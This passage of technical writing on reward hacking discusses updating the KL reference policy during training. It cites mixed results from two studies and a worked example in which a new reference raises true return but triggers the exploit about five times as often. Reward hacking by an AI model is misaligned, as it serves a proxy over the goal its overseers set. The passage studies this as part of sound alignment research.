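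Another reply is to update the reference as training improves the policy, but the evidence for this is mixed. Resetting the reference clearly helped in three of the four language models that Ackermann and colleagues tested. In the four simulated environments of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, replacing the reference after every round did not substantially improve penalized training, even though each round also included new preference data. The two studies differ in their tasks, penalties and reference policies, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

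A new reference can also have a higher true return than the original but be a worse starting point for further optimization. Suppose the designer in the three-answer example stops where the true return peaks on the KL-penalized path and adopts that policy as the new reference. It has a higher true return than the original reference, but it gives the exploit about five times as often. The covariance between the proxy and the true reward is also zero under this policy, so optimizing further along the path lowers the true return.
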